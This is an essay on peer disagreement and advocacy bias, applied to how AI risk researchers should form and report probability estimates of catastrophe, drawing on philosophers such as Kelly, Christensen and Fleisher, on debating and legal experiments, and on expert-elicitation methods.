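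A well-known theorem that seems to favour the conciliators doesn't apply to people who disagree about evidence they share. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people can't knowingly go on disagreeing if they start from the same probabilities, revise them by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's opinions. Kelly points out that people who start from the same probabilities already agree about what any piece of evidence would show, so people who disagree about shared evidence don't meet the first condition. Neither do the two camps on AI risk, who start from different assumptions about how quickly the world changes.

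By the time of *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), Kelly had softened his view. Suppose one person puts a claim at 20%, an equally qualified peer puts it at 80%, and their shared evidence supports 20%. If they weigh the two opinions equally, both end up at 50%, and the evidence makes no difference. Kelly finds this hard to accept. After they talk, they still have their original evidence, plus the fact that she said 20% and he said 80%. The two opinions are about equally strong and point in opposite directions, so the original evidence should still count. On Kelly's account, both should end up between 20% and 50%, and she should move less than he does.

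Splitting the difference can also make a shared mistake seem reasonable. In another of Kelly's examples, the evidence supports a credence of 30%, but two people misread it, arrive at 70% and 90%, and compromise on 80%. If equal weight is the right rule, 80% is now the reasonable credence for them to have, even though it is the average of two misreadings.

Kelly nevertheless thinks that someone who has read the evidence correctly should usually become a little less confident when others disagree. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture. She shows it to her colleagues one at a time, making sure they don't influence each other, and they all tell her it is unsound. She would be unreasonable to stay practically certain that it is valid. If the whole profession's verdict should lower her confidence, the first colleague's should lower it slightly. As more people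 give their opinions, those opinions come to outweigh the evidence, and with enough of them Kelly's view gives nearly the same results as equal weight. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* calls his challenge ingenious but still holds that equal weight, or something close to it, must be correct.

Kelly's later view gives only limited support to a researcher who wants to keep a high or low estimate of AI risk. A proof is about the strongest evidence anyone can have, whereas the arguments about AI are long and contested, and well over a thousand people have given their estimates. These differences seem to call for a large adjustment toward other people's estimates, although those estimates count for less than their number suggests. AI researchers have mostly read the same papers, whereas the mathematician's colleagues judged her proof separately.

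The larger difficulty is that both camps believe they have read the evidence correctly. Suppose a person from one camp in FRI's project puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and a person from the other puts it at 0.1%. If the first has judged the evidence well, both should end up between 10% and 20%. If the second has, both should end up between 0.1% and 10%. On Kelly's view, one of these answers is right, but he offers no way for the two people to find out which. He accepted in 2006 that working out what the evidence supports would often be hard. His view is more useful for judging people afterward than for advising them during a dispute.

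### When to distrust the experts

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more practical case against "modest epistemology", his name for the kind of deference that Lewis defends. He thinks that before deferring to experts, a person should ask whether the experts' institutions reward them for getting the answer right. One of his examples is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money. Yudkowsky isn't an economist, but he found the bank's critics convincing, and he didn't think its officials stood to gain much personally from a better policy. The bank later loosened its policy, and he took the growth that followed as a sign that the critics had been right.

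Someone who reasons like this has less need for a second estimate, because she already considered how far to trust the experts when she formed her first. But Yudkowsky was choosing between groups of economists, so he was still relying on other people's expertise. He could also check his judgment against what happened to the Japanese economy, whereas nobody can check an estimate of AI catastrophe this way. The question about rewards counts against both camps, because AI companies pay their staff to build the systems and safety researchers depend on funders who think the danger is serious.

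### The argument from candour

In a 2025 essay, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on that year's book, called on people who think the danger from AI is grave to have the courage to say so plainly, even if they work in policy. He argues that listeners pick up social cues, so someone who seems ashamed of her concern encourages them to dismiss it. If every expert softens her estimate to fit in with the others, the public can't tell how alarmed the experts are. Hinton came close to describing this when he explained why he kept his higher figure to himself.

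A small example shows how far the public could be misled. Five researchers have each studied the question separately and reached 50%, but each believes that the other four would say 10%. If each gives all five opinions equal weight and publishes the result, she publishes

$$\frac{50 + 4 \times 10}{5} = 18\%.$$

Readers see five experts who agree on 18% and don't learn that their five separate assessments all came to 50%. The researchers may not learn this either, and could take one another's 18% as proof that they were right to lower their own figures.

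The reverse can also happen. If all five reach 1% and each believes that the others would say 10%, they publish 8.2%, and the public hears an alarming figure from people who found hardly any danger. A researcher who shares LeCun's view that the risk is below 0.01% therefore has just as much reason to be candid. She can act on her own judgement by saying publicly that the danger is negligible, opposing costly safety rules and taking a job building the systems. Kelly's argument would support her too, if she has read the evidence correctly. So the steadfast position supports calm as much as alarm, and if everyone adopted it, confident people would be pressing governments to do opposite things.

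People can also be candid without acting on their own view. The researchers in the example could prevent the confusion by publishing their independent impressions alongside the 18%. Someone who really has moved to 18% isn't hiding anything when she reports it. Soares's complaint applies to people who conceal what they think, or who publish the compromise without disclosing their initial estimates.

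### Whether a view that nobody acts on is a conviction

A steadfast researcher can also use Ramsey's test, that people believe what they would act on, against colleagues who keep two estimates. If a colleague writes that AI will probably escape human control but lets this affect none of her decisions outside the lab, she has a hypothesis, and she claims too much authority for it if she calls it a conviction. Keeping the claim out of those decisions also means she loses little if it is wrong, since her papers still count toward her career. People who act on their views lose money or opportunities when they are wrong, so they have a reason to check.

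Fleisher could accept most of this, since he repeats in *How to Endorse Conciliationism* that a merely endorsed theory shouldn't guide practical decisions or policy advice. Other people would suffer much of any harm if a government acted on one. Acting on an estimate of AI catastrophe also probably wouldn't teach anyone much. If no catastrophe happens, an alarmed researcher can say that the world was lucky or that the warnings worked. An unworried researcher who turns out to be wrong may not survive to learn from it. Still, the complaint supports a reasonable demand that someone who has only a hypothesis describe it as one, especially to people outside her field.

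She also can't defend a confident belief by pointing out that it makes her work better. In *Disagreement*, an interview with Richard Marshall, the philosopher David Christensen imagines a psychologist telling him that he would work harder and make fewer mistakes if he believed he was God's gift to philosophy. The belief might lead him to many truths, but it would still be irrational.

### When both camps are reasonable

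Some steadfast researchers may appeal to rational polarization, as in the earlier example of two researchers who read the same three arguments and ended up at 88% and 13%. If neither has reasoned badly, perhaps neither has to change her mind.

Kelly describes a case that seems to support acting on one's own view. One person's credence is 70% and another's is slightly lower. Both credences are reasonable responses to the same evidence, and each person knew before they met that someone could reasonably hold the other's credence, so it is hard to see why meeting should change either one. A conciliator might answer that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence, so at least one of the two people must be unreasonable. Kelly thinks this is a very strong claim, but his own argument doesn't depend on its being false.

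Christensen used to think that conciliation needed something like this claim. He now thinks the question is whether people's methods lead them to the truth, and that people can reason well and still often be wrong. He told Marshall a story about two weather forecasters with the same training and data. One is confident it will rain tomorrow and the other is confident it won't. An oracle assures them that both have responded rationally to the data. But when they have disagreed in the past, they have been right equally often. The first forecaster should still become less sure of rain, because the oracle hasn't told her anything about the weather.

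Discovering that the AI camps have polarized rationally would be like hearing from the oracle. Suppose the two researchers disagreed in the same way about 100 separate events, and 50 of them happened. The first would have expected 88 and the second 13, so both would have been badly wrong without either being unreasonable. The discovery therefore doesn't justify keeping either figure. If anything, a researcher who learns that careful reasoning can lead to 88% or to 13% has less reason to trust her own figure. The discovery could still give the camps a reason to stop treating each other as foolish or dishonest, and it might show them which assumption to argue about.

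### How the dispute looks from outside

The conciliators' main answer is that confident people on opposite sides can't all be right. *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (Christensen, 2026) illustrates this with Jocko, a philosopher who has strong opinions on many disputed questions. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, two random respondents were likely to disagree on about half of 100 questions, and the philosophers didn't divide into a few large schools. If Jocko is right about most of his opinions, he must be either extremely lucky or exceptionally talented. It would be immodest of him to feel sure of either, so he shouldn't be confident in his opinions.

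This argument is weaker when applied to a single question with two main camps. If Jocko had to settle ten disputes by tossing a coin, his chance of getting all ten right would be 1 in 1,024. But a researcher could land in the right camp on AI risk with one lucky toss, without being exceptional. A 50% chance of being right doesn't entitle her to dismiss the other camp, and feeling sure doesn't improve her odds, because people in the other camp may feel just as sure. Kelly agrees that good and bad reasoning can feel the same, but denies that this makes them equally good grounds for belief.

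To give her camp better than even odds of being right, she needs a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on the arguments in dispute. Christensen's example is a pilot who calculates that he has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport, then notices that he is flying at an altitude where lack of oxygen can impair people's thinking while they still feel clear-headed. He shouldn't conclude that he is thinking clearly because his calculation seems right to him. In the same way, a researcher shouldn't conclude that the skeptics have reasoned badly because they reject an argument she finds convincing. A better forecasting record would be an independent reason to trust one side more.

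Christensen admits that he hasn't found a precise version of this rule. People can't check their own reasoning without using some of it, and it isn't clear how much they may use. In the dispute about AI, nearly everything that might show who is reliable depends partly on how dangerous one thinks AI is.

John Stuart Mill thought people could gain some assurance by facing their opponents. A researcher who has listened seriously to the best objections and still finds no fault in her view has some evidence that she hasn't overlooked anything. Christensen accepts this, but points out that the other side may have done the same. Both of FRI's camps did, and most of the gap between them remained. By his reasoning, each camp's failure to persuade the other counts against its view as much as the other camp's failure counts in its favour. He also thinks opponents are harder to dismiss in large disputes.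 Someone arguing with one friend may know that she is sober and rested and suspect that he isn't, but she can't suppose that a whole camp is drunk or tired.

### Whether conciliation defeats itself

Steadfast philosophers reply that many able philosophers reject conciliation, so a conciliator who follows her own rule should lose confidence in it. Fleisher distinguishes two versions of this objection, using the example of Connie, who adopts conciliation and then meets equally able colleagues who reject it.

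In the first version, Connie lowers her credence in conciliation below one half, so she is no longer justified in believing it and should give it up. In the second, she becomes more confident in steadfastness than in conciliation. If people should follow whichever theory they think is most likely, she should now be steadfast and keep her original confidence in conciliation. She would then have to both lower her credence in conciliation and leave it unchanged.

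Neither version shows that conciliation is false. Christensen offered Marshall a much milder rule for comparison. Under this rule, someone who forms an opinion after a few minutes' thought while high can't rationally keep it once she learns that 100 sober, cleverer and better-informed people have each thought about the question at length and rejected her opinion. Hardly anyone would object to this, but someone who accepted the rule after a few minutes' thought while high, and then learned that 100 such people had rejected it, would have to give it up. Steadfastness doesn't have the same problem, but in 2006 Kelly didn't claim this as much of an advantage. He noted that if the pressure of disagreement ever made him a conciliator, he would then see his change of mind as perfectly rational too.

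The philosopher Adam Elga suggested that conciliation should apply to everything except itself. Christensen thinks this exemption goes against the reasons for being a conciliator. Someone certain of the exempted rule would have to explain how she found the truth about rationality when so many specialists missed it.

Fleisher instead rejects an assumption behind each version of the objection. He denies that researchers should give up every theory they aren't justified in believing, or that they should always follow the theory they think is most likely. In a new field, people who did either would abandon ideas before anyone had explored them. Connie can endorse conciliation, defending and developing it while her credence in it stays at 40%, much as Ellie does with her theory about moths.

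That helps Connie at a philosophy conference, but not when she and an equally competent friend split a restaurant bill and get different answers. She can't appeal to a theory she only endorses. Fleisher replies that she doesn't need to. She has no reason to think the mistake is her friend's, so she should be less sure of her own answer even if conciliation is false as a general theory. People often act on reasons like this. For example, someone who doubts that morality is only about maximizing happiness can still buy a friend apples because the friend would enjoy them more than oranges.

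This answer is a problem for researchers who keep two estimates of AI risk. Fleisher accepts that philosophers disagree too much about conciliation for anyone to apply it as a general rule outside research. So a researcher can't justify lowering her estimate from 50% to 15% just by saying that people should conciliate. She needs reasons specific to the case, such as the superforecasters' record or signs that her own field attracts worried people. Such reasons are obvious in the restaurant case, but people disagree about whether forecasters' records on ordinary events are relevant to AI catastrophe.

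Fleisher also considers an optional addition to his view, that people should follow the rules of a theory they endorse while they are researching it. If Connie lowers a credence only because she endorses conciliation, she should use the lower figure only in that research, since it would be irresponsible to act on it elsewhere. AI researchers with two estimates do almost the opposite, using the adjusted figure for practical decisions and often their own estimate for research. To defend this, they must believe they have good grounds for the adjustment.

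Christensen thinks that a person can rationally keep conciliating even while she doubts that conciliating is rational. His example is Modini, a philosophy student who is 95% sure of one answer to a puzzle about choice. She lowers her credence to 75% after learning from a survey that a little over 70% of specialists agree with her and over 20% favour the other answer. Then she meets some senior students who believe that rational people trust their own minds and ignore evidence that they might be mistaken. She has good reason to think they understand rationality better than she does, so she comes to think they are probably right. She still keeps her credence at 75%, although it is irrational by their standard.

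Many philosophers think it is always a mistake to believe something in a way that one considers irrational. A natural defence of Modini is that she would rather be right than rational, and expects 75% to be closer to the truth than 95%. Christensen shows that this depends on how she measures closeness. Suppose she counts the truth as 1 if her answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and measures error as the distance between her credence and the truth. Since she thinks her answer is 75% likely to be correct, her expected errors are:

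$$\text{at 75\%:}\quad 0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.375$$

$$\text{at 95\%:}\quad 0.75 \times 0.05 + 0.25 \times 0.95 = 0.275$$

By this measure she should expect to do better by going back to 95%. A more popular measure squares each distance, which gives 0.1875 at 75% and 0.2275 at 95%, so she should expect to do better by staying at 75%. But philosophers disagree about these measures too. If the senior students prefer the first measure, a modest person will probably defer to them and lose her defence.

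Christensen concludes that Modini doesn't need the defence. When people learn that a belief is irrational, they should usually revise it, because whatever made it irrational probably also made it wrong. For example, a pilot short of oxygen makes mistakes about fuel, and a half-asleep detective suspects the wrong person. Modini has learned only that her credence breaks a rule about trusting her own mind, which has no bearing on the puzzle. She can keep her credence of 75% because it is a sensible response to what she knows about the specialists.

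A researcher who has lowered her estimate of AI risk can answer a steadfast critic in the same way. If the critic says only that her rule would undermine itself, he gives her no reason to think the lower figure is less accurate than her original one. Showing that the people she deferred to had never examined the arguments would give her a reason. Christensen admitted to Marshall that he is probably more confident in conciliation than conciliation allows. He doesn't try to work out how much weight people should give to evidence of their own fallibility, so two researchers who accept his argument could still adjust the same 50% estimate to very different figures.

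## Whether people can keep advocacy and belief apart

A researcher who keeps two estimates assumes she can defend a stark picture of AI for years without changing the credence she acts on. Lawyers make a similar assumption when they argue a client's case and expect to keep judging it fairly. Experimenters have tested this assumption by assigning people to sides at random and then asking what they believe. Because nobody picks their own side, a clear difference in belief between the two groups almost certainly comes from the task of arguing.

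### Debating competitions

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The organizers announce a motion, randomly assign teams to support or oppose it, and give them 15 minutes to prepare. Debaters filled in one survey just before they spoke and another after the hour-long debate.

For one motion, which regretted the EU's introduction of free movement, the survey asked debaters how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. A result above 35% would help the side supporting the motion. Debaters also estimated the chance that this side would win at least half of the debates in the other rooms, a question that measures how strong they thought the case was, separate from their view of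 their own skill. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one with a stake in the motion.

When the tournaments began, the two groups held the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7.2 percentage points apart on the facts and 5.9 points apart on who would win the debates in other rooms, with each group favoring its own side. These gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation. Donations didn't clearly differ until after the debate, and then only slightly.

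Hearing the other side for an hour did little to close the gaps. Debaters did learn from it, and the number of opposing arguments they could name rose from 2.8 to 3.5. But the gap on the facts only fell to 5.1 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and the gap in confidence rose from 6.9 to 7.9 at the two online tournaments. When the online debaters answered factual questions again the next day, the gap was still 80% as large as it had been just after the debates.

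Schwardmann and colleagues paid for accurate answers so that debaters would lose money by misstating their beliefs. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 at the online tournaments made no difference to debaters' answers on factual questions. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but that could be chance.

This is a weaker test than a tenfold increase suggests. Under the payment rule, a debater whose honest credence is $p$ and who reports $r$ wins the prize with probability

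$$1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2.$$

If arguing has moved a debater by four points, about half of the gap between the sides, correcting her answer raises her chance of winning by 0.0016. That is worth 8 cents when the prize is €50 and less than one cent when it is €5. Hardly anyone would make an effort for 8 cents, so the payments don't show that debaters were unable to recover their original view.

Debaters with more than the median years of debating experience shifted their beliefs about the facts by about 4 points, compared with 10 for the others. Their beliefs about the strength of their case shifted as much as the others' did.

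### Bargainers and lawyers

Law students change their minds about as quickly as debaters. In *Extension*, Spamann (2020) assigned students a side in a classroom legal argument, and within 40 minutes they were predicting that their side would succeed.

In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had 94 people negotiate in pairs over a mock lawsuit. Each person predicted what a judge would award and named a fair settlement. Some learned their side before reading the case materials, and others afterwards. Pairs who knew their sides before reading disagreed more on both questions, by roughly one standard deviation. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that bargainers evaluate information selectively and that this bias makes negotiations fail. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated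 the experiment and got broadly similar results, though Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the effects were only about half as large.

The 1995 experiment paid participants for accuracy. A 1993 experiment by Loewenstein and others, which had 160 participants and did not pay for accuracy, found effects of about the same size. That suggests payment didn't remove the bias, but the 1993 experiment compared opposing sides, while the 1995 one compared people who learned their side early with people who learned it late.

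Lawyers might be expected to do better, since their training warns them about this. *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reports ten experiments with 3,104 people in total. In the first, members of the public read about Harrison, a finance chief on trial for embezzlement, and learned at the outset whether he was guilty. They were then randomly assigned to defend or prosecute him in a simple computer game, with $10 bonuses for the best players. They also judged whether good and bad deeds from his past reflected his "true self". Defenders said that 77% of the good deeds and 33% of the bad ones did, compared with 48% and 69% respectively for prosecutors.

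Two of the experiments used 200 professional lawyers each, whom a survey company identified through public employment records (Melnikoff, 2020, *Reporting Summary*). The lawyers imagined representing either a chemical company or the former employee it was suing over trade secrets. In the first experiment, they gave their opinions without arguing the case, and lawyers for the employee thought better of his character than lawyers for the company did. In the second, lawyers could enter a $200 lottery by correctly judging whether he had stolen the secrets. The gap in their opinions of his character was smaller but didn't disappear. However, the lottery didn't reward them for judging his character accurately.

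The table puts the main results in standard deviations. The figures for lawyers are approximate conversions from the published statistics.

| Experiment | People | Belief | Paid for accuracy | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loewenstein and others, 1993 | 160 laboratory subjects | Fair settlement; judge's award | No | 1.09; 0.83 |
| Babcock and others, 1995 | 94 laboratory subjects | Fair settlement; judge's award | Yes | 1.09; 0.93 |
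| Hippel and Hoeppner | Laboratory subjects | Fair settlement; judge's award | As in 1995 | 0.65; 0.39 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | 473 debaters | Facts; strength of case | Yes | 0.26; 0.23 |
| Melnikoff and Strohminger | 200 lawyers | Employee's character | No | 0.7 |
| Melnikoff and Strohminger | 200 lawyers | Employee's character | Only for judging guilt | 0.4 |

Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that laboratory studies exaggerate the effect, partly because journals prefer striking results and partly because experimenters choose topics on which people easily persuade themselves. In their own study, the shift in factual beliefs was more than three times the average on a motion about hiring private armies to fight terrorism, and there was no shift on a few other motions.

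People who keep two estimates mostly care whether a role affects what someone does outside it. Melnikoff and Strohminger tested this by telling people they would soon campaign for or against another player in a mock election. First, in a task described as unrelated, participants could reward that player for honest answers in a quiz and fine him for cheating. Future supporters gave him about 4.1 cents for each honest answer and took 3.0 cents for each dishonest one, while future opponents gave 3.6 and took 4.2. The role did affect how people spent money in an unrelated task, though some of the opponents' harshness may have been ordinary rivalry, since they were also running against him.

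### From an afternoon to a career

In the debates, a 7-point gap between the sides means each side moved about 3.5 points, which multiplies the odds by about 1.15 for someone near 50%. The same multiplier would raise a 10% estimate of AI catastrophe to 11.3%, which wouldn't matter much. The odds that FRI's two camps put on catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 150, so one such shift explains almost none of the disagreement.

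Repeated shifts over years might explain more. If ten projects each multiplied a researcher's odds by 1.15, her estimate would rise from 10% to about 31%. These experiments can't show whether shifts accumulate like that or level off after the first, because none followed people for more than a few days.

Researchers also choose their side, whereas debaters are assigned one at random, and this could make the drift in researchers' beliefs smaller or larger. Someone who was already alarmed when she took up AI safety has less room to become more so. But a debater knows that her side was assigned by chance and can discount her enthusiasm for it. A researcher who grows more confident over five years has also seen five years of evidence, and she can't easily tell how much of her added confidence came from the evidence and how much from defending her work.

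Schwardmann and colleagues mention two groups who have spent longer in a role. Financial advisers invest their own money in underperforming funds that they earn commission for selling. Around the 2007–08 financial crisis, sales staff at mortgage providers did worse with their own property investments than people outside the business. Years of selling may have changed these private decisions, but it is equally possible that people who already liked the product took jobs selling it. Schwardmann and colleagues call the connection speculative.

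None of these experiments involved estimates of AI risk. FRI's adversarial collaboration did track such estimates, and they barely moved, but its participants had joined their camps long before it started. A direct test would ask newcomers to the field for both estimates, randomly assign them to different research programmes, and ask again every year. A funder with more good applicants than places could assign them by lottery.

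Advocacy may bias a researcher's guess about what sensible colleagues think, as well as her own independent impression. Several of these experiments asked people to predict what a neutral outsider would decide. The bargainers predicted a judge's award, and the debaters predicted the verdicts of impartial adjudicators in other rooms. Both groups expected outsiders to lean toward their own side. If advocacy affected only the researcher's independent impression, averaging it with other people's views would limit the effect. Suppose her impression gets one-fifth of the weight in her all-things-considered credence, and defending her work raises it from 20% to 30%. The credence she acts on would then rise by just two points. But averaging won't correct a guess about her colleagues that is too close to her own view, so she would do better to look up a survey.

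Another of Melnikoff and Strohminger's experiments offers some evidence that expecting to prosecute someone, rather than just learning what a prosecutor does, affects what people believe about him. They told all participants that Harrison was innocent. Some expected to prosecute him, while others memorized the prosecutor's instructions but knew they would never act on them. Those who only memorized the instructions still thought well of his character, while the future prosecutors found his bad deeds as typical of him as his good ones.

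This favours the one-credence account of research, in which someone reasons from a supposition without promising to defend it. Fleisher's endorsement includes a duty to defend the theory, which makes it much closer to the prosecutor's job. Still, memorizing the rules of a game takes a few minutes, whereas someone who spends three years designing tests on the assumption that AI systems deceive people may come to believe that they do, even if she never argues for it in public.

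### Whether a role-player can replace a believer

Endorsement might also be less useful to a field than sincere belief. In an experiment published in 2001 by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, people who heard a genuine dissenter came up with more and better solutions to a problem than people who heard a devil's advocate. If research works the same way, a field that replaces its believers with endorsers will lose some of the benefit of disagreement.

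How much advocacy loses without belief depends on why the role-players did worse. Listeners may not bother to answer an objection if they know the speaker doesn't mean it. That would be a problem for Ellie, the entomologist who defends a theory she thinks is probably false, because she admits her doubts when people ask. But if the role-players did worse because they had little invested in their position, Ellie should do better, since she chose her theory and wants it to succeed.

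In the debating tournaments, debaters whose beliefs at the start of the tournament happened to match their side received slightly higher marks from the adjudicators. The relationship was weak and may be due to chance, and Schwardmann and colleagues say it needs confirming. At most, then, a skilled speaker argues slightly worse for a position she doesn't believe.

An endorser could also become as effective as a believer by coming to believe the view she advocates. Her field would then have a genuine dissenter, but she would lose the separate credence she meant to use for everything outside her research.

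### What might limit the drift

Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to remove the bias. Spamann reminded law students that predicting a result requires more neutrality than arguing for it, and their bias didn't shrink. Melnikoff and Strohminger warned participants in one experiment that their role could bias them and that they had to judge Harrison fairly to win. The gap between defenders and prosecutors was about half what it had been in the first experiment. The warning may have helped, but the two experiments took place nearly two years apart and differed in other ways.

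Writing down both estimates with a date takes little effort, and the AI Futures forecasters already publish theirs this way. The best time to start is before joining a project, since the bargainers who read the case before learning their roles were less biased. But a record won't prevent drift. The online debaters answered the same factual questions at the start of the tournament and on the second day, and their answers still moved toward the sides they had argued. With a record, a researcher can at least see how far her estimates have moved. If she also notes which evidence changed her mind each time, she can check whether that evidence justifies the total change.

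She could also work on the other side's case. Debaters prepared almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and this imbalance accounted for about 44% of the shift in their confidence but only 14% of the shift in their factual beliefs. A balanced list of arguments would therefore probably leave much of the bias in place. Schwardmann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which prompting people to consider the opposing side made their arguments more balanced. Babcock and Loewenstein report that debiasing bargainers can make negotiations less likely to fail.

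Changing roles goes further, and the change in the debaters' beliefs suggests it might work. Before the debates, debaters whose politics fitted the motion were 4.6 points more inclined than the rest to believe facts that supported it. Afterwards this gap was 1.4 points. Many had just argued against their own politics, which may be why this gap shrank while the gap between the assigned sides didn't. Schwardmann and colleagues had no comparison group that only listened, so hearing the arguments could have been enough to shrink it. Moving to an unrelated subject probably won't help, because the shift in factual beliefs lasted overnight even though the debaters had argued about something else in between. An AI safety researcher who wanted to change roles would have to spend time building the best case that the danger is small.

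Outside review has somewhat better support. At the online tournaments, adjudicators who had no side to argue answered the same factual questions as the debaters. Their answers would have won the prize 69% of the time, compared with about 65% for the debaters. They also predicted the debaters' bias well, expecting a gap of 10.5 points on the facts (the actual gap was 7.8) and 7.7 points in confidence (the actual gap was 7.2). They were only moderately good at predicting which motions would produce the largest shifts, so a reviewer could probably estimate how much advocacy shifts beliefs on average, but not how much it has shifted a particular researcher's.

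The adjudicators were experienced debaters who were not arguing that day, so they had no side to defend. Reviewers like that are harder to find for AI risk, because many of the people who know the arguments best have built careers on one side or the other.

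## Which estimate to give when advising on policy

When an official asks a researcher how likely AI catastrophe is, he has a decision to make and may be asking other people too. She could give him her independent impression, her all-things-considered credence, or a recommendation that makes sense under either estimate. Which of these helps him depends on how he will use the answer.

### Counting one opinion twice

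Suppose the official consults two equally good experts. Nora's independent impression is 50% and Paul's is 2%. If both report these figures and the official weights them equally, his estimate will be 26%.

But Nora knows what Paul thinks and regards him as a peer, so she averages the two figures herself and tells the official 26%. Paul makes no adjustment and reports 2%. The official averages their reports and gets 14%. He meant to give the two experts equal weight, but Paul's impression gets three-quarters of the weight because it also makes up half of Nora's report.

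Lewis raises this problem even though he wants people to defer almost completely. In his example of the tree, Beatrice raises her estimate from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%, while Adam keeps his. A third friend, Charlie, looks at the tree and estimates 40%. If he averages that with Adam's 80% and Beatrice's new 60%, he gets 60%, whereas using Beatrice's original 40% would have given him 53%. Adam's opinion has been counted one and a half times. In a large group, nobody could tell from the final estimates how many times each opinion had been counted.

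The mistake favours stubborn people. In *Six Roles for Inclination*, Ash and Violet are equally reliable doctors who reach conflicting diagnoses of the same patient. When they learn that they disagree, Ash suspends judgement and Violet keeps her diagnosis, as each always does. If the patient hears only their final opinions, he may conclude that Violet is probably right, because she is sure and Ash is undecided. He would then be favouring the less modest doctor, with no reason to think her diagnosis is better.

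Lewis and Barnett both recommend reporting impressions and letting the recipient combine them. Lewis thinks the credence "by my lights" is usually the most helpful one to publish and the all-things-considered one is usually for private use. Barnett says a doctor giving a second opinion should report her inclination if the patient will weigh it equally against the first doctor's view. A patient who tells the second doctor what the first one said should ask for an independent assessment.

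People can accept this advice whatever they think about conciliation. Conciliators and steadfast philosophers disagree about people who have studied the evidence themselves. Both agree that someone who hasn't studied it should weigh the opinions of those who have, and most officials haven't studied it.

If the experts report their impressions, the official can also choose how to combine them. The right method depends on how reliable each expert is and how far their judgements depend on one another, so Barnett doesn't recommend a plain average. If the official prefers the geometric mean of odds, Nora's 50% and Paul's 2% give him 12.5%. He couldn't have worked that out from Nora's 26% unless she had also told him how she reached it.

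### When nobody else is testifying

A legislator who hears Nora's 50% estimate but not the 2% estimate may well conclude that the risk is 50%, although Nora herself would bet at 26%. Nora's all-things-considered credence is more useful in this case because it includes the opinion the legislator won't hear. Barnett's advice to doctors is for patients who will compare two opinions, whereas a patient who sees only one doctor needs that doctor to take account of what other doctors think.

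Hearing several witnesses doesn't fully solve the problem, since somebody chose them. If a committee invites Paul and three people who share Nora's impression, the average is 38%, which would be a poor guide to a field that is evenly split. A witness who knows the field can correct for this by telling the committee how unrepresentative the panel is.

Nora often can't tell how people will use her answer. She may be the only witness on the day, but a year later a civil servant may copy her figure into a table with nine others. The safest course is to give both numbers and explain how they are related. She can tell the committee that her own assessment is 50%, that a colleague she respects says 2%, and that she would plan on 26%. A politician could still quote whichever figure suits him, but others could check the record. Giving both also protects her from the suspicion that she doesn't believe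 her own figure, which might arise if she published only 50% but visibly planned around 26%.

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for governments, used words instead of probabilities in its January 2025 edition to describe what experts thought about the danger that people lose control of AI. Some thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Bengio, who chaired the report, has given his own figure of around 20% for catastrophe when asked in interviews. Keeping that figure out of the report makes sense, because governments would probably have taken it for the verdict of the whole group. But without numbers, officials have to guess what "likely" means and can't combine the experts' opinions.

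### Formal elicitation

Engineers and scientists have procedures for collecting expert judgements when data are scarce, for example about accidents at nuclear plants or eruptions of a particular volcano. The best known is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book. It weights experts by how well they do on test questions, in these steps:

1. An analyst writes "seed" questions in the experts' field. She knows the answers or soon will, and the experts don't.
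2. For each question, every expert privately gives three values. He thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest.
3. The analyst counts how often the true answer falls into each of the four intervals these values create. For a well-calibrated expert, the long-run shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
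4. She gives each expert a calibration score and multiplies it by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. Experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight.
5. She uses the resulting weights to average the experts' answers to the questions she actually cares about.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With $N$ seed questions, observed shares $s_i$ and expected shares $p_i$, it is approximately

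$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ \ge\ 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. On 20 questions, an expert whose answers fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 into the four intervals scores 1. An expert with a count of 3, 7, 7 and 3 was too sure of himself, since six answers fell outside his ranges when he expected two, and he scores about 0.10. At 5, 5, 5 and 5 the score is about 0.00014. If all three gave equally narrow ranges, the last would have practically no influence, however eminent he was.

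Other procedures try to keep first estimates independent. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts study a question and privately write down an answer. A facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers, the group discusses them, and each expert then privately gives a revised answer. The facilitator usually combines the revised answers. These may include some deference, but everyone has seen the same first answers and the facilitator still has them on file, neither of which was true when Nora averaged and Paul didn't.

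An official could use most of this for AI risk. Private first estimates are as easy to collect on this subject as on any other. Weighting experts by calibration is more doubtful. Seed questions could cover next year's spending on computer chips or scores on a new test of AI systems, but an expert who predicts those well may have no special insight into catastrophe. The experts' ranges are also meant to miss the true answer one time in ten, so they don't test whether someone who says 0.1% should have said 0.01%.

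### How people quote Hinton

Hinton explained the difference between his two figures, above 50% and 10 to 20%, when he gave them, and Nora should do much the same. Later quotations show how easily the explanation is left out.

If Anyone Builds It quotes Hinton's sentence about the higher figure but stops just before he explains why he doesn't usually give it. It accurately introduces the figure as one of his "personal estimates", and by Lewis's and Barnett's standard this is the right kind of figure for a list of individual opinions. But a reader who doesn't know that Hinton has another estimate will naturally assume he would plan on this one.

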